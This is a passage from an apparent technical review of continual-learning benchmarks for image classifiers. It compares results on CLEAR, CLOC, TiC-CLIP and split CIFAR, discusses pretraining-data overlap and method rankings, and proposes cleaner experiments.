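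The organisers' slides, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *CVPR 2022 VPLOW Workshop Challenge Track*, make a case for updating with a ResNet18 on CLEAR-100:

| Training data | Test bucket | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket 1 | 1 | 42.0% |
| Bucket 1 | 2 | 39.4% |
| Bucket 1 | 10 | 36.6% |
| Buckets 1 and 2 | 2 | 48.9% |
| Buckets 1 to 10 | 10 | 67.2% |

On bucket 10, the updated model beats the original by 30.6 points. The slides present this as the benefit of continual learning, but the updated model has also trained on ten times as many photographs. The original model lost only 5.4 points between the period it was trained on and the last one, so most of the gain probably comes from more data, whatever its date. Training a model on ten buckets' worth of photographs from the first period alone would show how much of the gain comes from the extra data.

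The winning entries beat the organisers' baseline by more than 20 points on CLEAR-10 and more than 40 on CLEAR-100. Methods designed to prevent forgetting contributed little, and the organisers had found them about as accurate on CLEAR-10 as continuing to train without them. The most promising entries replayed images from earlier buckets and altered their training images heavily, for instance by pasting part of one photograph into another. Some also used larger networks or sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work well when changed slightly.

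The organisers concluded that the choice of training images matters, that altering images improves generalisation, and that generalisation is the bottleneck for continual learning on real data. The last conclusion seems right for CLEAR, but all of these techniques also improve ordinary image classifiers on shuffled data. The challenge score did little to separate better adaptation to change from better classification in general, because it combined next-domain accuracy and forward transfer with in-domain accuracy and backward transfer, which don't test on later photographs. A team could therefore win with a classifier that was more accurate in every period but had no special ability to handle change.

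### Pretraining data from after the test images

Outside the challenge, most researchers start from a network that someone else pretrained, often on web images collected after CLEAR and CLOC end in 2014. Such a network may have learned what laptops look like in the benchmark's later years before it trains on the first bucket, and it may even have trained on some of the test photographs.

Lin and colleagues' results show how much the choice of pretrained features can distort a comparison. They fitted a linear layer once on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, never updated it, and got 93.6%. The best model that did update used features from bucket 0 and got 91.4%. From the scores alone, the model that never updated would seem better at adapting.

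Lin and colleagues point out that networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained on images from CLEAR's period. ImageNet also has human labels, including labels for several kinds of computer, while bucket 0 has none. The 93.6% may therefore be due as much to better supervision as to later photographs. Training the same network on labelled images from before 2007 would separate these two effects, but there may not be enough such images.

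Pretraining does not always hide drift, since Holzinger and Colletti's frozen encoders still lost accuracy on later Yearbook portraits. An encoder's features may represent a new hairstyle well, but the classifier trained on them has no examples showing which label now goes with it. A pretrained model can therefore still benefit from updates. Comparing an updated classifier with a frozen one on the same features measures that benefit, which final accuracy alone can't show.

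Vision-language models such as CLIP make the problem worse. CLEAR's photographs end in 2014, but OpenAI trained CLIP on web data up to 2020. During its work on CLIP, OpenAI also selected 15 million captioned images from YFCC100M, the source of both CLEAR's and CLOC's images, so CLIP's training data may well include some of the benchmarks' images.

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) used a frozen CLIP model on CLEAR for a related task, distinguishing photographs of known classes from photographs of anything else. For each period, the method recalculates the typical CLIP output for each class from labelled images and trains only two numbers, which weight different measures of similarity. Frozen CLIP makes the class predictions. The performance measure is the share of unknown images that the method wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. With 100 known classes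 and unknown images from the COCO dataset, this share rose from 17.4% in period 2 to 20.5% in period 8. For DPM, the earlier method that T-QPM extends, it rose from 41.5% to 46.7%.

Naiknaware and Sekeh attribute such increases to accumulated drift. But CLIP's training data are newer than both periods, so period 8 was not future data for CLIP. The later photographs may instead be harder to separate from COCO. T-QPM also receives labelled images from each period it is tested on, so its results are closer to in-domain than to next-domain accuracy.

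Some of the numbers are also doubtful. For MCM, a baseline that uses CLIP without any training, the share of wrongly accepted images on CLEAR-100 rises by exactly 8.2 points with each of five different sets of unknown images. For LoCoOp, another baseline, it rises by exactly 6.0 points all five times. Separate measurements would rarely agree so closely. The paper also gives two values for T-QPM, apparently under the same conditions: 17.4% in the main comparison and 10.3% where it examines the method's settings. T-QPM may well be a better detector than DPM, but these results are weak evidence about drift.

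### Testing beyond the training cut-off

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested existing CLIP models on images from after their training data and trained new models from scratch in date order. They built three datasets of dated images with captions for this. TiC-DataComp has 12.7 billion pairs from web crawls between 2014 and 2022, TiC-YFCC has 15 million from Flickr between 2008 and 2014, and TiC-RedCaps has 12 million from Reddit between 2011 and 2020. The main test is retrieval, in which the model matches images with their captions.

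OpenAI's CLIP models scored about 8% lower than newer models from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection, on retrieval with data from 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's models did worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016, while the newer models held steady. This suggests that the age of their training data caused the gap, although the training data also differs in other ways. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19, a word that hardly existed when OpenAI collected its data.

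The gap was much smaller for classification into ImageNet's fixed classes, at about 1% on average and about 4% for motor vehicles. CLIP has more trouble with new subjects than with new versions of familiar objects. Like ImageNet, CLEAR and CLOC use fixed labels, so the smaller gap is probably a better guide to how quickly a large pretrained model would become outdated on them.

Garg and colleagues also report that old and new models did about equally well on Flickr data, and conclude that some kinds of data don't shift enough to hurt accuracy. If the test used TiC-YFCC, it can't support that conclusion. The photographs in TiC-YFCC end in 2014, and even OpenAI's CLIP was trained on data up to 2020, so neither group of models was tested on photographs newer than its training data.

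The models trained from scratch avoid this difficulty because their past is known exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct retrievals for images from the latest training period and from later ones:

| Training at each step | TiC-YFCC, same period | TiC-YFCC, later | TiC-DataComp (large), same period | TiC-DataComp (large), later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 48.4 | 23.7 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
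| New data and an equal-sized sample of old data | 60.4 | 27.1 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| All data so far | 60.2 | 27.6 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| All data so far, from scratch, with more computation | 61.8 | 26.9 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

The first three methods continue training from the previous model. Retraining from scratch used 2.5 times as much computation on TiC-YFCC and 4 times as much on TiC-DataComp. On later images, it scored less than a point higher on TiC-DataComp and slightly lower on TiC-YFCC. A company that updates its model every year can apparently continue training the old one and do about as well on future retrieval.

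Old data helped on the small dataset but made almost no difference to performance on later images with the large one. This fits the results on CLEAR, where old photographs help a network that lacks data and have no effect on one that has plenty. Favouring the more recent old images didn't help either. Garg and colleagues tried halving each past year's share of the old images at every step, and results on later images stayed within 0.1 points of those from an equal share for each year. New data made up half of the training set in both cases, which may explain why the mix of old images mattered so little.

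The drop on TiC-YFCC, from about 60% to 27%, is too large for drift alone to explain. Garg and colleagues removed the test pairs from the training data, but other photographs from the same albums could remain, often with nearly the same caption. As on CLOC, such near-copies would inflate accuracy on the training period. The average over later years also gives more weight to the early, least trained models, as CLEAR's forward transfer does.

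TiC-CLIP also avoids the conflict over learning rates on CLOC. Each yearly update starts at a high rate, so the model learns quickly, and ends at a rate near zero, so its weights have almost stopped changing when it is tested. Garg and colleagues found that starting later updates at a lower rate reduced accuracy. This schedule works for yearly updates, but not for a model that is tested after every batch, because there is no time to lower the rate before each test.

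Garg and colleagues found early evidence that a popular CLIP-based filter for selecting training images is biased towards older images. Models trained on the filtered data did 6% better on standard benchmarks but more than 5% worse on dated retrieval. CLEAR avoids this particular bias because CLIP ranked the images in each bucket separately.

A dated test set also becomes too old to test newer models on future data. TiC-DataComp ends in 2022, which was late enough to test OpenAI's original CLIP but is too early for a model pretrained on web data from 2025. Testing such a model requires photographs taken after its cut-off. Upload dates aren't enough to identify these, because people post old photographs and repost existing ones, and the model may have trained on an earlier copy.

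## Whether class-incremental benchmarks can stand in for a dated stream

Researchers test most continual-learning methods on class-incremental benchmarks, and often on nothing else. If a method's rank on such a benchmark predicted its rank on CLEAR or CLOC, researchers could compare methods without building a dated stream.

### What artificial splits leave out

Lin and colleagues built CLEAR partly because they objected to the sudden changes between tasks in benchmarks such as Split-CIFAR, where a model may train only on cats and dogs and then only on ships and trucks. Most change in the world is smoother than this. They argue that sudden changes can make the problem harder than it needs to be, because knowledge from earlier tasks doesn't carry over to later ones.

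Some problems have no separate tasks. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, give the example of a robot that pushes boxes with different contents. The right push depends on the box's centre of mass, which can lie anywhere, so no boundary separates one task from the next. If the mix of boxes gradually changes, the robot may have to get worse at some old ones to improve on those that have become common. A class-incremental benchmark counts all such forgetting as failure. Mitchell and colleagues argue from examples rather than measurements. They accept that incremental classification is a useful problem, but they object that many papers claim the best results in continual learning after testing on nothing else.

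Classes in these benchmarks also never return. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues that this lack of repetition causes much of the forgetting, and that replay would have a smaller advantage if classes recurred in the stream. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner controls its own replay but not the repetition in its environment. Ski resorts, for instance, reappear in CLOC every winter whatever the model stores. *LTLZinc* (2025) similarly objects that traditional benchmarks can't test how a model responds to things that recur in cycles.

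If this argument is right, replay's lead should shrink when classes return, and existing results can test whether it does. The table compares replay with methods that try to protect the old model. LwF imitates the old model's outputs, and EWC++ penalises changes to important parameters. The first row comes from Li and colleagues, the second from Lin and colleagues, and the rest from Arockiaraj and colleagues, who used two sizes of ViT, a pretrained network.

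| Benchmark | Do classes return? | Replay | Protecting the old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 in ten groups | no | 63.7% (iCaRL) | 44.9% (LwF) |
| CLEAR-10, next-domain accuracy | yes | 78.1% | 78.8% (LwF) |
| CIFAR-100 in ten groups, larger ViT | no | 44.9% | 10.6% (EWC++) |
| CORe50, larger ViT | yes | 85.9% | 78.7% (EWC++) |
| CORe50, smaller ViT | yes | 79.0% | 79.0% (EWC++) |

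The results match the prediction. On split CIFAR-100, EWC++ scores about what a model would get by recognising only the newest of the ten groups. On CORe50, where the same objects reappear against different backgrounds, its score is much closer to replay's or equal to it. CORe50 is an artificial domain-incremental benchmark, so the effect doesn't require real dates, and keeping the labels fixed seems to be enough. iCaRL does more than replay images, so the first two rows are a less direct comparison than the others.

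Another common objection to class-incremental benchmarks is that they allow unlimited training time. Li and colleagues tested this by letting methods use each image only once, in batches of ten. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL's average accuracy was 63.7% with repeated passes and 19.7% with a single pass. The drop was much smaller for RanPAC, which trains a classifier on features from a frozen pretrained network. Its final accuracy was 91.8% in ordinary training and 88.1% in a single pass. The objection therefore applies mainly to networks trained from scratch.

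Lanzillota and colleagues show that minimising the average loss over all past tasks amounts to assuming that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones. The usual score, final accuracy over every class seen so far, relies on the same assumption because it gives the oldest classes as much weight as the newest. That assumption may fail on CLOC, where a region that supplied many photographs in 2008 may supply few in 2013.

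### GDumb

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested these doubts experimentally in *GDumb* (2020). GDumb keeps a memory of up to k images. After it has seen n classes, each class has a quota of k/n images. GDumb stores a new image only if its class is new or below its quota, and if the memory is full, it removes a random image from the largest class. It trains a network only when someone needs predictions, each time from scratch and on the memory alone.

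GDumb matched or beat specialised methods in almost all of the ten set-ups that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tried, including some designed by the inventors of the rival methods. They called this alarming. GDumb discards its network each time it retrains, so it can't build on anything an earlier network learned. If it still wins, high scores on the benchmark depend more on a balanced sample and enough training time than on continual learning.

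On CLEAR, GDumb's next-domain accuracy under the streaming protocol was 67.4%, compared with 78.1% for replay. With pretrained features, GDumb scored 85.8% and replay 91.4%. Lin and colleagues take GDumb's poor results as a sign that CLEAR changes smoothly, and that a model therefore benefits from building on its predecessor.

GDumb's quota rule may offer a less interesting explanation. Lin and colleagues gave it a memory of 3,300 images, or 300 for each of the 11 classes. The first bucket contains exactly 300 images per class, so it fills every quota, and no later image can enter because no new classes arrive. If the software followed the published rule, GDumb retrained on the first bucket for the entire decade and was in effect a frozen model.

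The scores fit this explanation. With pretrained features, the first-bucket classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to 82% by the tenth bucket, which implies roughly 85% on the buckets in between. GDumb's next-domain accuracy under the same split protocol was 85.0%, so its failure on CLEAR is poor evidence of smooth change. Lin and colleagues also found that continuing from the previous model always beat starting again, which supports their conclusion better.

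GDumb no longer wins on split benchmarks either. Arockiaraj and colleagues compared it with replay, using the larger ViT and giving each method 500 stored images. On CIFAR-100, GDumb scored 41.0% and replay 44.9%, though GDumb's result varied by 20 points between runs. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, GDumb scored 8.9% and replay 41.0%. A memory of 500 holds only two or three images for each of those classes, and GDumb trains on nothing else, while replay also trains on every new image as it arrives. The 2020 warning applies to benchmarks with few classes and a large memory, and applies less to class-incremental testing in general.

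### The case for artificial splits

A researcher can download CIFAR-100 in minutes, run dozens of experiments in the time that one pass through CLOC would take, and change one thing while holding the rest fixed. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) say that split benchmarks take little compute and are reproducible and controlled, and credit them with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting.

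Li and colleagues tested two ways of grouping classes from five datasets, which included small colour photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers and clothes. In one, each group of classes came from a single dataset. In the other, they shuffled the classes across datasets, so a group could contain the digit 7, dogs and aeroplanes. For the shuffled version, they had in mind a home robot that meets a new plant and a new pair of shoes on the same day. With shuffling, RanPAC's final accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.0%, and it dropped from second to eleventh place among 20 methods. iCaRL's accuracy barely changed, from 81.2% to 81.8%, but it rose from eighth to second. Because the classes were the same in both tests, the grouping is the likely cause of these changes.

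A dated stream can't isolate the effect of one change, because it records a single history in which cameras, users and places all changed at once. Retraining with another random seed shows how much the training varies, but not how a method would have done if phones had spread more slowly. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and found none that varied the speed of change while presenting the data in the same way. CLEAR changes gradually and arrives in large blocks that a model can revisit, while CLOC arrives in a single pass and its speed of change is unspecified. If a method does well on one and badly on the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

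However, split benchmarks are less standardised than their reputation suggests. According to Korte and colleagues, researchers run Split-CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per group, and commonly redraw the groups and their order for each run. Results reported on "Split-CIFAR-100" in two papers may therefore come from quite different training sequences. CLEAR and CLOC are better on this point because the dates fix the order.

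### What CLEAR and CLOC leave out

New classes do appear in practice, such as when a shop starts to sell a new kind of product or a wildlife camera records a species for the first time. The set of classes in CLEAR and CLOC never changes, so neither can test whether a model could add "tablet computer" to its classes in 2010 without losing its ability to recognize "laptop". Lin and colleagues left a class-incremental version of CLEAR to future work.

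Hemati and colleagues offer a partial compromise with streams in which classes first appear at different times and then return at intervals the researcher controls. Their replay method uses these natural repeats and corrects for classes that return less often. It beat other kinds of replay on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Such streams address the objection about repetition and keep the experiment controllable, but a returning class looks the same as before because its images come from the same static dataset.

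All these benchmarks also assume that a model's output has no effect on what it sees next. Lanzillota and colleagues start from a general setting in which each action can influence the next observation, and treat supervised learning as the special case without that influence. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, emphasise that an agent that explores poorly can fail to collect the data it needs to adapt. A photo service can face a milder version of this problem, which neither CLOC nor Split-CIFAR can measure. If its classifier decides which pictures appear in search results, it influences what people look at and perhaps what they photograph.

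*CLDyB* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for pretrained models, also criticizes existing benchmarks, including CLEAR, for staying fixed while pretrained models grow stronger. When pretrained features are strong, both class-incremental benchmarks and dated streams can end up testing the features. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' test on split CIFAR-100, a classifier on top of a frozen ViT reached 85.6%, almost twice replay's score.

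### Do methods keep their rank?

Arguments about realism matter less if the same methods do best on both kinds of benchmark. Arockiaraj and colleagues report recent scores on CIFAR and CLEAR for eight older methods and their own method, DuoCL. The table shows online accuracy with their largest compute budget. They give no comparable ranking on CLOC, so the last column gives Ghunaim and colleagues' 2023 real-time results for the seven methods that both teams tested.

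| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLEAR-10 | CLEAR-100 | CLOC (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DuoCL | 64.8% | 36.6% | 92.7% | 84.0% | – |
| Replay | 64.4% | 28.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% | 20.3% |
| ACE | 61.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 76.6% | 19.4% |
| aL-SAR | 61.6% | 24.0% | 84.7% | 65.6% | – |
| LwF | 63.2% | 9.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 18.7% |
| RWalk | 57.6% | 9.2% | 78.0% | 60.6% | 16.1% |
| MIR | 49.3% | 8.2% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 11.9% |
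| PoLRS | 45.5% | 17.5% | 62.7% | 48.7% | 13.6% |
| GSS | 40.3% | 9.7% | 51.4% | 30.6% | 9.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A ρ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the eight older methods, ACE moves from fourth on CIFAR-10 to first on CLEAR-10, replay from first to second, and LwF from second to fourth. The other five keep their ranks. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/504 = 0.83.

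That looks high, but it needs a comparison with how much rankings change for other reasons. The same formula gives the following values for the scores of Arockiaraj, Ghunaim, Li and their colleagues:

| Change between the two rankings | Methods | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to CLEAR-10 | 8 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 to CLEAR-100 | 8 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 to CLOC | 7 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 to CLOC | 7 | 0.75 |
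| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Five datasets, classes regrouped | 20 | 0.65 |
| CORe50, larger ViT to smaller ViT | 13 | 0.43 |

Switching from CIFAR-100 to CLEAR-100 reorders the methods about as much as switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, or as regrouping the classes of the same five datasets. Changing only the size of the network on CORe50 reorders them more. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) found that the ranking of five methods on CIFAR-100 and four MNIST-like datasets also depended strongly on how many of the network's layers the researchers trained. Rankings in continual learning are generally fragile. With only eight methods, the difference between 0.67 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

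The compute limits can also explain why CIFAR and CLEAR agree, because methods that need more compute skip more batches on every dataset. Leaving aside aL-SAR, which adjusts how much compute it uses, the older methods rank on both versions of CLEAR exactly in order of compute, from least to most, with replay and ACE tied for the least. The number of arithmetic operations would have been enough to predict almost the whole ranking.

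Replay and ACE use the same amount of compute, so comparing them avoids this problem, and which one does better depends on the benchmark. Replay does better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at all three compute budgets, while ACE does better on CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100 at all three. On CLOC, replay is slightly ahead. Choosing by CIFAR results would therefore select the better method for CLOC but the worse one for CLEAR. Since the ranking also differs between CLEAR and CLOC, the two dated streams can't stand in for each other either.

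Something other than the order of the images may have reversed the result. Arockiaraj and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and batches of 10 on CIFAR, but a ResNet-50 and batches of 128 on CLEAR. They also don't state in their main text whether the CIFAR classes in this comparison arrived group by group. If they did, online accuracy would reward a model for guessing among the classes of the current group, much as it rewards copying recent labels on CGLM.

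The frozen version of DuoCL shows that a method can score near the ceiling of a class-incremental benchmark with no way to discount outdated data. Its classifier depends only on running totals, which are the same whatever order the data arrives in. New classes therefore can't make it forget old ones, but it also can't give recent photographs more weight. It still scored 85.6% on split CIFAR-100, only 4 points below ordinary training on the whole shuffled dataset. Full DuoCL beat the frozen version on CLOC, but it also led by 2.2 points on split CIFAR-100, so its lead on CLOC may not come from tracking change.

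### The same images in a different order

The cleanest test would keep the images and change only their order. Korte and colleagues ran a simulated version of this test. They moved the parameters of a small "teacher" network gradually along a path and trained a "student" network to copy the teacher at 50 points on that path, in forward, reverse or random order. Reversing the order reversed the pattern of which parts of the path the student retained best, and in random order, retention no longer depended on position along the path. The student had only ten inputs and two outputs, so the simulation shows that order alone can affect retention but doesn't measure how much it matters for photographs.

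For photographs, Cai and colleagues' experiment with batch sizes on CLOC comes close to testing this. Larger batches clearly hurt performance only when the images came in date order, so a setting chosen on shuffled data can be a bad choice for the same data in date order. But they compared training settings rather than continual-learning methods, and they did not try presenting the regions one group at a time.

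A researcher could run a fuller test on CLEAR-100 by holding out the last bucket as future data and training each method on the other nine buckets three separate times: in date order, in random order, and in ten groups of ten classes, each with images from all nine buckets. The researcher would keep the network, number of updates and memory the same, and test every final model on the last bucket. If the methods ranked the same after class-by-class training as after date-order training, the artificial split would be a fair substitute for the dated stream when comparing methods. The difference between each method's results in random order and date order would show how much it gains or loses from chronology.

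The number of groups could affect the answer. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Korte et al., 2026) kept the stream, model and training budget fixed, and found that forgetting and backward transfer changed with how the stream was cut into tasks. The researcher would need to repeat the test with, say, five and twenty groups before trusting the ranking.

### Which benchmark suits which claim

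| Claim about a method | Suitable test |
| --- | --- |
| It adds new classes without losing old ones | a class-incremental benchmark, with several groupings and orders |
| It copes with classes that come and go | a class-incremental stream with repetition |
| It copes with one known change, such as a new background | a domain-incremental benchmark such as CORe50 |
| It keeps up as familiar things change their look | next-domain accuracy on CLEAR, beside a frozen model |
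| It follows changes in how common each label is | CLOC, scored far enough ahead to rule out repeated labels |
| It adds new classes while old ones change | a dated stream that introduces each label when it first appears, which neither CLEAR nor CLOC does |

Using class-incremental tests to choose which methods to run on dated photographs would save compute, but it would be a mistake in a study of adaptation. On split CIFAR-100, LwF trailed iCaRL by almost 19 points, so this screening would probably have removed it. On CLEAR, however, LwF had the highest next-domain accuracy of the nine methods that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch.
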